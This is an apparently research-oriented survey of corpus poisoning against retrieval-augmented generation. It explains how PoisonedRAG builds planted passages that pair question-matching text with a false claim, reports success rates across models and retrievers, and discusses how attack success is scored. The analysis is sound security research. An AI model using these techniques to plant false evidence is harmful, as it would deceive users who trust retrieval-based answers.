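# How Few Planted Passages Change a Retrieval-Augmented Answer

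## How a planted passage reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a store of text, or corpus, before it answers a question. Many AI search tools and customer-support assistants work this way. The corpus can hold millions of passages, and its operator often does not control everyone who writes for it. Someone can therefore add text that makes the system give a false answer of their choosing, which is called corpus poisoning. Since 2024, researchers have reported success with five added passages per question, and sometimes with one, in corpora of millions.

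### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever, which picks passages, to a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Their corpus was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million 100-word chunks. Changing the corpus can change the system's answers without retraining the language model. This lets an operator update the system with a newer corpus, but it also lets an attacker alter answers by planting passages.

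*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the retriever and explains it with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A keyword search may miss a passage saying that the actor Sala Baker is best known for playing the villain Sauron in the films, because "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common. A dense retriever instead uses a neural network to turn every text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this system). The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for a question and a passage that answers it.

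To compare the two, the retriever multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q and E_P are the networks that embed the question q and the passage p. If each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.27 against one at (0.2, 0.9). The system embeds all its passages in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and passes the k highest-scoring passages to the language model. Many poisoning experiments set k, the retrieval depth, to five. The model reads the question and the k passages together and answers "Sauron". *Confundo* (2026) points out that working systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, so a passage is usually a piece of a longer document.

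The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true. Suppose someone adds a passage to this corpus stating that the villain of the trilogy is Gandalf. It is on topic and answers the question directly, so it should score well for much the same reasons as the passage about Sauron. If both rank in the top five, the model receives two incompatible answers.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, follows *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, which is the false answer the system should give, then adds N planted passages for that question. N is the poison budget. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus, query the language model, or see the model's parameters. A black-box attacker also has no access to the retriever. A white-box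 attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic for some products, such as NVIDIA's ChatRTX, that use a publicly available retriever by default.

*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on what earlier ones have in common. In that model, the attacker can publish a new page but cannot modify or delete existing content, so genuine passages stay in the corpus and compete with planted ones for the same k places. Other details vary from paper to paper, so reported success rates do not always apply to the same kind of attacker. For example, *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one planted document per question, while *ShieldRAG* (2026) lets the attacker access the corpus, a considerably stronger assumption.

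*DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages among the public routes for planting text, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private ones. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Planting passages differs from poisoning the training data, which alters the language model's parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents in the training data compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Planting five passages among millions also takes few documents, but it leaves the parameters unchanged. A planted passage matters only when the retriever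 returns it, so deleting it should undo the damage. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested this with five planted passages per question. The passages moved 90 of 100 questions to the target answer, and removing them reversed 87 of the 90.

Prompt injection plants an instruction telling the model what to output, whereas the passages discussed here make a false statement about the world. Both can enter the system by the same route. For comparison, Zou and colleagues planted instructions in the same corpus and got the target answer for 62% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 97% when they planted false statements. Much of that gap may come from retrieval, since only 73% of the instructions reached the top five results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 99% of the instructions reached the top five and the success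 rate was 93%. Existing detectors also catch planted instructions fairly reliably, which is another drawback for an attacker.

### Earlier work

Before 2024, researchers had already contaminated evidence stores, mostly to see how far accuracy would fall. Du, Bosselut and Manning (*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, 2022) generated ten false articles for every claim a fact-checking system had to judge. One system's accuracy fell from 73% to 29%, and to 35% when they let through only one contaminated sentence. (They also tried altering existing documents, which the later threat model rules out.) Pan, Kan and colleagues (*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, 2021) added fake versions of Wikipedia passages to a question-answering corpus of one million. Their best model's score fell from 62% to 48% with a large untargeted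 mix of fakes, and to 30% when the fakes changed the answers to the test questions. Yikang Pan and colleagues (*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, 2023) added one fake document per question to 21 million passages, and deliberate fakes cut accuracy by between 14% and 87% across their systems and two question sets. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, 2023) attacked the retriever, largely without using misinformation. They used its parameters to build near-meaningless strings of words that scored highly against many questions at once. With ten such strings, at least one reached the top 20 for 98% of Natural Questions test queries on one vulnerable retriever, but the strings hardly worked on retrievers they weren't built for.

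### Two conditions, and how each fails

PoisonedRAG combined these lines of work in an attack that aims to produce a particular false answer. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks in the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that it influences the model's answer once retrieved, which they define as producing the target answer when the passage is the model's only context.

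A planted text can meet the retrieval condition and still rarely change the answer. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the target question, all of them reached the top five on Natural Questions, but the system gave the target answer 3% of the time. Strings made by Zhong and colleagues' method reached the top five 99% of the time but produced the target answer for 1% of questions. Neither kind of text contained a claim that the model could use as an answer.

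Failure at retrieval, by contrast, is often partial. Zou and colleagues also planted plain false statements that they had not tailored to the retriever. On Natural Questions, only 48% of these reached the top five, and the attack's success rate was 69%. On MS MARCO, whose corpus consists of web pages, the figures were 36% and 57%. But on HotpotQA, 99% reached the top five and the attack succeeded every time, so an ordinary false statement on the right topic can sometimes rank highly without tailoring. They also tested text optimised to force the target answer out of a model, which never reached the top five and succeeded for 2% of questions. Failed retrieval may not fully explain that low success rate. The text was optimised on a small model, Vicuna-7B, but tested on PaLM 2, so it might have failed even if it had been retrieved.

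Chen and colleagues re-ran seven published attacks and found that retrieval and success generally rose together, though there were large exceptions. One method got 99% of its passages retrieved and succeeded for 49% of questions, while another got 98% retrieved and succeeded for 84%. It therefore helps to report retrieval and the answer separately, as *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) does. The paper records whether a planted document appears in the top k, at what rank, and by what margin it beats the best genuine one. It also records how often the model gives the false answer and how often it abstains.

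### The success rate as a sum

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. (How to decide that an answer matches is a matter of some dispute.) It splits along the same line as the two conditions:

ASR = Σ P(m) × f(m), summed over m from 0 to the smaller of N and k

P(m) is the chance that exactly m planted passages reach the top k. The flip rate f(m) is the attack success rate when exactly m of the k retrieved passages are planted. If a single planted passage reaches the top k for 90% of target questions and flips the answer to half of those, the attack success rate is 45%, plus a small contribution from f(0), the rate at which the model gives the false answer when no planted passage is retrieved. That contribution need not be zero, since three of the 90 false answers in *Prevented is Not Protected* remained after every planted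 passage was removed.

In PoisonedRAG's black-box trials on Natural Questions, with five passages planted per question and five retrieved, 96% of the planted passages reached the top five, an average of 4.8 per question. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five retrieved, and the flip rate rose from 48% with one to 100% with all five. Given those flip rates, an average of 4.8 implies an attack success rate of roughly 96% to 98%, whatever the distribution P(m), which is consistent with the 97% they measured.

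The formula is exact only if f(m) is measured on the questions for which m planted passages were retrieved. Here it comes from a controlled test, which assumes that those questions are typical, and they may not be. When the corpus has little genuine evidence on a question, planted passages should be easier to retrieve and may also be more likely to change the answer, so multiplying two averages could understate the attack's effect. This hardly matters at a 96% retrieval rate, but it could matter a lot at 50%.

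Corpus size and N affect the answer through P(m), because they determine which passages compete for the k places. Retrieval depth affects both terms of the formula, because a larger k admits more planted passages and also puts more genuine ones alongside them.

### Three ways to state a budget

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts. This gives a very different impression when reported as five passages per question, 500 passages in total, or 0.019% of the corpus. They ran the questions in ten batches of ten, so if each batch began with a clean corpus, only 50 planted passages, or 0.002% of the corpus, were present at a time.

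| Study | Planted for each question or claim | Total planted | Genuine texts | Planted as a share of genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, Natural Questions | 5 passages | 500 | 2,681,468 | 0.019% |
| Zhong and colleagues, Natural Questions | no fixed number | up to 500 | 2.6 million | under 0.02% |
| Yikang Pan and colleagues, Natural Questions | 1 document | about 1,700 to 4,100 passages | 21 million | 0.02% or less |
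| Du and colleagues, fact-checking | 10 articles | 995,829 | 5,416,537 | 18% |

The top two rows show that attacks with similar shares of planted passages can differ in both their targets and their measure of success. Both attacks planted up to 500 passages in essentially the same corpus. Zhong and colleagues targeted any question a user might ask, which works out to about one passage for every seven of the 3,452 questions that accompany the corpus. They counted an attack as successful if a planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question they targeted and counted an attack as successful only if the system gave a specific false answer.

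The planted share of the corpus also shrinks as the corpus grows, even if the attacker does the same work. The total number of planted passages is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much foreign text to look for. Passages per question is the natural measure of what it takes to produce one false answer, because planted passages of this kind have little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system, it retrieved black-box planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

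## Five planted passages among millions of texts

The claim that five passages are enough comes from PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues posted online in February 2024 and published in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. Several later papers reuse its questions and planted passages, so its design choices affect their results too.

### The experiment

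Zou and colleagues tested their attack on three sets of questions, each with its own corpus. The corpora for Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, and the one for MS MARCO comes from the web. From each set they drew 100 random closed-ended questions, which have a specific factual answer, such as when the iPhone SE came out. They had GPT-4 write a false answer to each and checked by hand that it differed from the correct one. The false answers did not have to be plausible. For example, the false answer to a question about the most stable mineral at the Earth's surface was diamond, while the correct answer was quartz.

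The researchers planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved five (N = k = 5). In the default setting, a dense retriever called Contriever picked the passages and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers. They also tried two other retrievers (ANCE and a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO) and seven other language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna. They instructed the model to answer from the retrieved passages and to say so if it could not find the answer.

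### A passage in two parts

Each planted passage joins two pieces of text. One resembles the target question, which brings the passage into the top five retrieved passages. The other states the target answer in about 30 words as though it were fact. For example, the iPhone SE came out in March 2016, but the planted text describes Apple introducing it on April 15, 2015.

Zou and colleagues split the passage into separate parts because the retrieval and generation conditions can conflict. The attacker can then work on one condition without undermining the other.

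In the black-box attack, the first part uses the wording of the question, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever. In the white-box attack, an algorithm uses the retriever's parameters to adjust that part until the passage scores higher against the question.

Neither version takes much effort. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 attempts, depending on the question set, to write a claim that met the generation condition. When weaker models (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-7B or Vicuna-7B) wrote the claims with two examples to guide them, the black-box attack still succeeded for 79% to 99% of questions.

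### Results

The table gives the black-box results. The last column is the share of the five retrieved passages that the attacker had planted, averaged over questions.

| Question set | Texts in corpus | Correct answers without the attack | Attack success rate, PaLM 2 | Attack success rate, all eight models | Planted share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% | 96% |
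| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% | 89% |

The choice of language model made little difference. LLaMA-2-7B, one of the smallest, gave the target answer as often as GPT-4 on Natural Questions, and the lowest rate overall was 88%, for Vicuna-7B. Small gaps between models are probably due to chance, because each rate was measured on 100 questions. A measured rate of 97% is compatible with a true rate from about 92% to 99%.

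These rates cover all 100 questions, including those the system would have got wrong anyway. PaLM 2 answered 70 of the Natural Questions correctly without the attack and gave the target answer to 97 with it, so the attack must have turned at least 67 correct answers into the chosen false ones. By the same arithmetic, the minimum is 79 for HotpotQA and 74 for MS MARCO.

Changing the retriever also had little effect on Natural Questions (95% to 97%) and HotpotQA (99% to 100%). On MS MARCO, success fell from 91% to 83% with the version of Contriever trained on that dataset, even though planted passages took slightly more of the top five places. That training might have helped it fill the remaining places with better genuine evidence, but with 100 questions the drop could also be chance.

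The black-box attack worked about as well in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with success rates of 94% to 100%. It also worked on fact-checking, where the system gave the attacker's chosen verdict on 97 of 100 target claims.

### Testing each part alone

Zou and colleagues also planted the repeated questions and the plain false statements described earlier, which are the two parts of this passage, separately. The table compares these results with those for the combined passage. The first figure is the attack success rate with PaLM 2, and the figure in brackets is the share of the top five passages that were planted.

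| Question set | Question part alone | Claim alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3% (100%) | 69% (48%) | 97% (96%) |
| HotpotQA | 6% (100%) | 100% (99%) | 99% (100%) |
| MS MARCO | 2% (100%) | 57% (36%) | 91% (89%) |

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the attack needed both parts. Adding the question part to the claim at least doubled the number of planted passages retrieved and raised the attack's success rate by 28 and 34 percentage points, respectively.

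On HotpotQA, the claim alone was enough for retrieval, probably because the genuine evidence for a question is usually spread over more than one Wikipedia article. Each genuine passage then matches only part of the question, whereas a claim written to answer the question can mention everything in it. This explanation is an inference that fits the retrieval figures, as Zou and colleagues say only that the claims are relevant to the questions.

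The comparison attacks described earlier, such as planted instructions and near-meaningless strings, never beat the combined passage on Natural Questions or MS MARCO. Planted instructions came closest on MS MARCO, with 71% against the combined passage's 91%.

### Why access to the retriever hardly helps

A white-box attacker knows exactly how the retriever scores text, but this gave little advantage in Zou and colleagues' tests. They write that the white-box attack was more effective in most cases, but it did better in only 11 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three question sets. It did worse in 10 and equally well in three, and the white-box and black-box versions both averaged 94%.

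The main reason is that the white-box attack had little room to improve retrieval. Black-box passages already took between 89% and 100% of the top five results, and the white-box attack raised this to between 94% and 100%. It might help more against a retriever that ranks black-box passages poorly.

The adjustment also seems to make passages less persuasive. The default algorithm swaps words to raise the similarity score, which leaves the first part of the passage close to gibberish. When all five retrieved passages were planted, black-box passages succeeded for 99% to 100% of questions and white-box ones for 93% to 97%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swaps slightly damage the meaning, and that a readable question at the start of a passage may make the model more likely to use the claim that follows.

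A second algorithm, which replaces words only with synonyms, gives some support to the first explanation. It raised white-box success on HotpotQA from 94% to 98%, but on the other two datasets it got fewer passages retrieved, and success fell to 93% and 84%. The adjustment also takes about 26 seconds of computing time per passage with the default algorithm, while the black-box version takes almost none.

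### Replacing the evidence

The attack planted five passages for each question and the system retrieved five, so whenever it retrieved all the planted passages, it retrieved no genuine ones. Each set had 100 questions, for a total of 500 retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, about 480 of these were planted. Even if the remaining 20 all belonged to different questions, about 80 of the 100 questions had no genuine passage. On HotpotQA, almost every question had none.

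The MS MARCO result is less extreme. Genuine passages held about 55 places in the retrieved results, so for at least 45 questions every retrieved passage was planted. The true number is probably higher, because when one planted passage ranks badly for a question, others are likely to as well.

The headline rates therefore mostly measure what happens when false evidence replaces genuine evidence. They are much less informative about whether planted passages can change a model's answer when it receives both. When a model is instructed to answer from its passages and all five agree, only what it learned in training could contradict them, so it is perhaps not surprising that all eight models usually gave the answer in those passages.

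The 48% flip rate for one planted passage among five suggests that persuasion is harder. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduces a single-passage attack, states that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those giving the correct answer. The 48% figure neither confirms nor refutes this, because some of the other four passages may have been on topic without containing the answer.

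The attack is still realistic, because filling all five places with planted passages is an effective way to get a false answer from a system that reads only five. But we cannot assume that the 97% figure holds for a system that reads many more.

### Where the attack failed

Zou and colleagues found two kinds of failure. The first occurs when a genuine passage is retrieved alongside the planted ones. For the question of who wrote the song "What Child Is This?", the planted passages credited John Newton. But a genuine passage stating that William Chatterton Dix wrote the lyrics in 1865 also reached the top five, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

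In the second kind, the planted passage includes the correct answer. For a question about the name of the ion CH3COO⁻, which is acetate, the target answer was "sulfate ion". The language model that wrote the claim presented the new name as part of an imaginary universe and mentioned the ion's usual name. GPT-3.5 then answered "acetate ion". More planted passages would not necessarily fix this, because the model can pick out the correct answer even when every passage it is given is planted.

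Leaked answers of this kind may partly explain why the attack failed on 1% to 7% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model. Genuine passages are very unlikely to be the cause, because almost none reached the top five. The paper does not break down the failures by cause, and in some cases the model may have relied on its own knowledge or declined to answer. An attacker could avoid many of the leaks by checking the claims more carefully, so the attack could succeed more often than reported.

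### Reruns on newer models

The eight language models originally tested all date from 2023 or earlier. Three later papers repeated the five-passage attack on other models without a defence, but they gave the models different numbers of passages to read, which greatly affects the results.

| Rerun | Model | Passages read | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edemacu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94% | 88% | 82% |
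| Edemacu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2 | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| Edemacu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2 | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Edemacu and colleagues | LLaMA-3 | 2 | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| *Prevented is Not Protected* | Llama-3-8B | 5 | 96% | 92% | not tested |
| *Prevented is Not Protected* | Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 95% | not reported | not tested |
| *Prevented is Not Protected* | Mistral-7B | 5 | 100% | 98% | not tested |
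| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 10 | 77% | 80% | 87% |

*Prevented is Not Protected* matches the original design most closely, with the same retriever and also five retrieved passages. Its attack success rates of 92% to 100% confirm the original result on somewhat newer open models. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-70B resisted the attack no better than Llama-3-8B, despite having almost nine times as many parameters.

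The paper also recorded how often each system gave the target answer without any planted passages. On HotpotQA, this rate was 17% with Llama-3-8B, 8% with Llama-3.1-70B and 19% with Mistral-7B. A model can give the false answer by mistake, or mention it in passing and still be scored as giving it. The attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 96%, but after subtracting this baseline, the planted passages changed the result on 79 questions. Zou and colleagues do not subtract such a baseline from their rates either.

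In a further test in the same paper, the researchers took the questions on which the attack had succeeded with Llama-3-8B and left only one planted passage in the context at a time. For all 96 HotpotQA questions and 91 of the 92 Natural Questions, at least one of the five passages was enough by itself for the attack to succeed. The model evidently did not need to see the claim five times. The extra passages seem to matter mainly because they take places that genuine evidence would otherwise fill.

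In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) gave the model only two passages. Planted text made up 83% to 100% of that material, so their test also measures the effect of replacing most or all of the genuine text. Attack success rates were highest for LLaMA-3, but the planted text doesn't account for all of its apparent vulnerability. Even with a clean corpus, LLaMA-3 gave the target answer to 31% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 8% to 9% for the three GPT models.

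Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, used the passages that Zou and colleagues released but had the model read ten passages, five planted and five others. GPT-4o gave the target answer to only 23% to 40% of questions, and its answers contained the correct answer for 63% to 73%. When GPT-4o read two passages, in the test by Edemacu and colleagues, its accuracy was between 0% and 13%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with GPT-4o often being able to find the right answer when genuine evidence is available.

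Llama-2-13B was much less able to do so. With ten passages, it still gave the target answer to 77% to 87% of questions, down from 91% to 98% in the original five-passage test. Replacement therefore explains most of the headline result, but a weaker model can still give the target answer when half the passages it receives are genuine.

Corpus size may also matter in some settings. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a 2026 reproduction by J. Lin in which success fell as the corpus grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. The original results, in corpora thousands of times larger, show that this decline is not inevitable.

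Evidence on more recent commercial models is less direct. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, but they planted ten passages per question and always had a defence in place. When a language model screened the retrieved passages first, the attack succeeded for 63% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 65% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Behind the same filter, these models were no harder to mislead than three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral 8x7B, where the attack succeeded for 60% to 64% of questions.

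Both are small models by their makers' standards. Jiao and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that the released passages succeeded 0% to 8% of the time. But they report results for those models only with their own filter in place, which removed at least 95% of the planted passages before the model could read them. The low rates are therefore evidence about the filter and don't show how either model would respond to five planted passages without it.

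## How attack success is scored

The success rates reported so far depend on how researchers decide whether an answer matches the target answer. Zou and colleagues used substring matching, which counts an attack as a success if the target answer appears anywhere in the system's output. The rule takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. It works reasonably well for short answers, but it is less accurate when a model discusses conflicting passages instead of picking an answer.

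### Matching text

Exact match is a stricter rule that requires the output to be identical to the target answer. Zou and colleagues rejected it because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Llama-3-8B's answers from a clean corpus exactly matched the reference answer for only 16 of 100 HotpotQA questions. When a language model judged the answers to 200 other HotpotQA questions by meaning, it accepted 87 (44%) and gave no clear verdict on another 80.

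Substring matching avoids this problem but produces both false positives and false negatives. Zou and colleagues give an example of each from GPT-4. Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the model answered that John Williams wrote it in an alternate universe, but Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. This counts as a success because the answer contains the target, "John Williams". Asked how many seasons of *From Dusk till Dawn* there are, the model answered "two", which counts as a failure because the target was "2".

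Converting number words to digits would fix the second error, but simple text matching can't distinguish a response that asserts the target answer from one that only mentions it. Very short target answers can also produce false matches. A substring search for "no", for example, finds it inside "I don't know".

A stricter version of the rule also requires the correct answer to be absent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, attribute this version to Zou and colleagues, but the *Phantom* answer names both composers and still counted as a success, so the original rule evidently lacks this requirement. The stricter version would score that answer correctly, but Wang and colleagues show two ways in which it fails:

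- One question asked for the date of the first underwater cable beneath the English Channel. The correct answer was 1850 and the target answer was 1851. The system replied that both were correct, depending on the meaning of "laid". The stricter rule counts this as a failed attack, although the false date now looks as good as the true one.
- Another question asked where the mitochondria are in a sperm cell. The target answer, "head and midpiece", contains the correct answer, "midpiece". An output that repeats the target answer word for word can therefore never count as a success.

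Matching also requires the whole output. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, an early version of the test software saved only the first line of one defended system's answers. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, the measured attack success rate was 26%, and it rose to 91% once the researchers recovered the full answers.

### Human scores

Zou and colleagues checked substring matching against their own reading of five models' answers to Natural Questions. The table gives the attack success rate under each method.

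| Model | Black-box, substring | Black-box, human | White-box, substring | White-box, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

Substring matching gave a higher success rate than human scoring in eight of the ten comparisons. For GPT-4 under the black-box attack, the rates were 97% and 92%. The largest gap between the two methods was eight points. The scoring method can also affect comparisons between attacks. On Vicuna-7B, the white-box attack's success rate was eight points higher than the black-box attack's under substring matching, but only two points higher under human scoring.

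These gaps understate how often the two methods disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A five-point gap could come from five false successes, or from eight false successes and three false failures. Still, the human scores support the main result, since none of them is below 86%. The check is weaker because the people who scored the answers had also designed the attack.

### Language models as judges

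Many papers since 2025 use a language model as a judge. The judge typically takes the question, the target answer and the system's answer as input, and classifies whether the system gave the target answer as its own. A good judge should score both of Zou and colleagues' examples correctly.

Most papers that check their judge against people report high agreement. Wang and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 293 of 300 answers. The judge in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) matched them on 98 of 100, and the judge in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) on 147 of 150. Rerunning the *Logic Hijacking* judge on a sample reproduced 99.1% of its verdicts. In *ToxicRAG*, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 285 of 300 answers.

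A judge and annotators can disagree on individual answers and still report similar success rates. In *ToxicRAG*'s HotpotQA sample, they disagreed on seven of 100 answers, and the judge counted 78 successes to the annotators' 75. On MS MARCO, both counted 54 successes despite disagreeing on four answers.

Some agreement also occurs by chance, especially when most answers have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

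κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the HotpotQA sample, these are 93% and 64%, so kappa is 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The results in *Prevented is Not Protected* are less reassuring. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also label an answer "uncertain". Each row of the table shows how the two methods scored one set of 100 answers from Llama-3-8B without a defence.

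| Question set | Planted passages per question | Contains the target answer | Judge: endorses it | Judge: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 59 | 25 |

Substring matching gave an attack success rate 19 to 33 points higher than the judge's. Counting every uncertain answer as a success would still leave a gap of 8 to 16 points. The scoring method also changed how effective the TrustRAG defence appeared. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, substring matching counted 60 successes with or without TrustRAG, while the judge counted 11 with it and 35 without. Many of the answers produced with TrustRAG mentioned the target answer only to question or reject it.

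It is unclear how far to trust this judge. In a blinded check of 95 answers, it gave a definite verdict on 69 and was uncertain about the other 26. People agreed with 64 of the 69 verdicts. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, which may partly explain why this judge looks worse than the others. But scoring rules differ most on difficult cases, so high agreement on a random sample of mostly clear answers may be weak evidence of how well a judge scores the difficult ones.

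A judge isn't always more accurate than text matching. *FAIRP* (2026), a study of poisoned image retrieval, compared both methods with human labels of whether 300 answers were correct. Text matching agreed with the human labels on 93.7% of the answers, and the judge agreed on 92.0%.

A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions define success. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) added a judge to catch correct answers worded differently, but still counted any answer that included the target as a successful attack. Under that definition, the *Phantom* answer could count as a success. In *Cordon-MAS*, the judge disagreed with people twice, both times because it counted a hedged mention as an endorsement, so the reported success rates may be slightly too high. *ToxicRAG*, like Wang and colleagues, uses one model both to write planted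 passages and to judge the answers, which adds a risk of shared errors.

### Five possible outcomes

An attacked system can give the target answer, another wrong answer, no answer, the correct answer, or both the correct and target answers. A failed attack can therefore still leave the user without a correct answer.

*Prevented is Not Protected* includes examples of the second and third outcomes. One question asked which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship. The correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's target answer was Pongal, but the system answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". Another asked which occupation David Yates and Pietro Germi shared, and the system replied that it did not know (both were directors). Both count as failed attacks, even though the system did not answer either question correctly.

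Wang and colleagues give each answer one of four labels and report two success rates. The strict rate counts only answers that support the target claim alone, and the inclusive rate adds those that treat both claims as plausible. The table shows the four outcomes, calculated from their published rates, for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one PoisonedRAG passage planted per question in a system without a defence.

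| Model | Target answer only | Both | Correct answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 1 | 44 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 15 | 27 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48 | 5 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 46 | 4 | 39 | 11 |

For GPT-5.2, the strict and inclusive rates differ by one point, but for Gemini 3 Flash they are 56% and 71%. Qwen3.5-Plus has the lowest attack success rate on both measures, yet it gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.2 because 11 of its answers supported neither claim. Hedging can be more common in systems that try to reconcile conflicting passages. In one such system, copies of a model debate the evidence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, Wang and colleagues' own attack had a strict rate of 39% and an inclusive rate of 64%.

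Counting abstentions and correct answers separately can also help explain why one model is more vulnerable than another. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* compared gpt-oss-120b with Llama 4 Scout across 432 configurations. The attack success rate was about 17 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b, while abstentions were 8 points lower and correct answers 9 points lower. On balance, about half of the extra successes replaced abstentions rather than correct answers.

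### The denominator

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) counts successes over all target questions, as Zou and colleagues do. But PaLM 2's accuracy without an attack was only 70% to 83%, so some of the successful attacks on it did not replace a correct answer. Newer models also get some questions wrong without an attack. On the same three sets of questions, the five models that Wang and colleagues tested answered 60% to 77%, 60% to 85% and 75% to 89% correctly.

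Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before an attack and gives the target answer to 50 afterwards. If 28 of those 50 are among the 70 it first answered correctly, the two rates are:

- Over all questions: 50/100 = 50%
- Over questions first answered correctly: 28/70 = 40%

The other 22 successes come from the 30 questions that the system first got wrong, a rate of 73%. This pattern is plausible, because a system without good evidence on a question has less to counter a planted passage. The totals alone would allow the rate on questions the system first got right to be anywhere from 29% to 71%, so calculating that rate requires results for each question. The choice of rate hardly matters for PoisonedRAG's 97% on Natural Questions, where the rate on questions first answered correctly is at least 96%.

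Both denominators are useful. The first shows how often users receive the attacker's answer, including when a falsehood replaces "I don't know", which also does harm. The second shows how often an attack overturns a correct answer.

Other papers score success differently. *ToxicRAG* counts a success only if the system's answer without the attack did not already match the target. By that standard, the 60 HotpotQA successes with one planted passage in *Prevented is Not Protected* would fall to 46. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* scores only the cases where the planted passage reached the top k, which leaves out retrieval failures. Wang and colleagues' own attack had an average inclusive success rate of 74% over all Natural Questions, but 88% over those for which the system retrieved the planted passage.

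### Sampling error

Many papers follow Zou and colleagues in testing 100 questions from each set. For a success rate p measured on n questions, the Wilson method gives this 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

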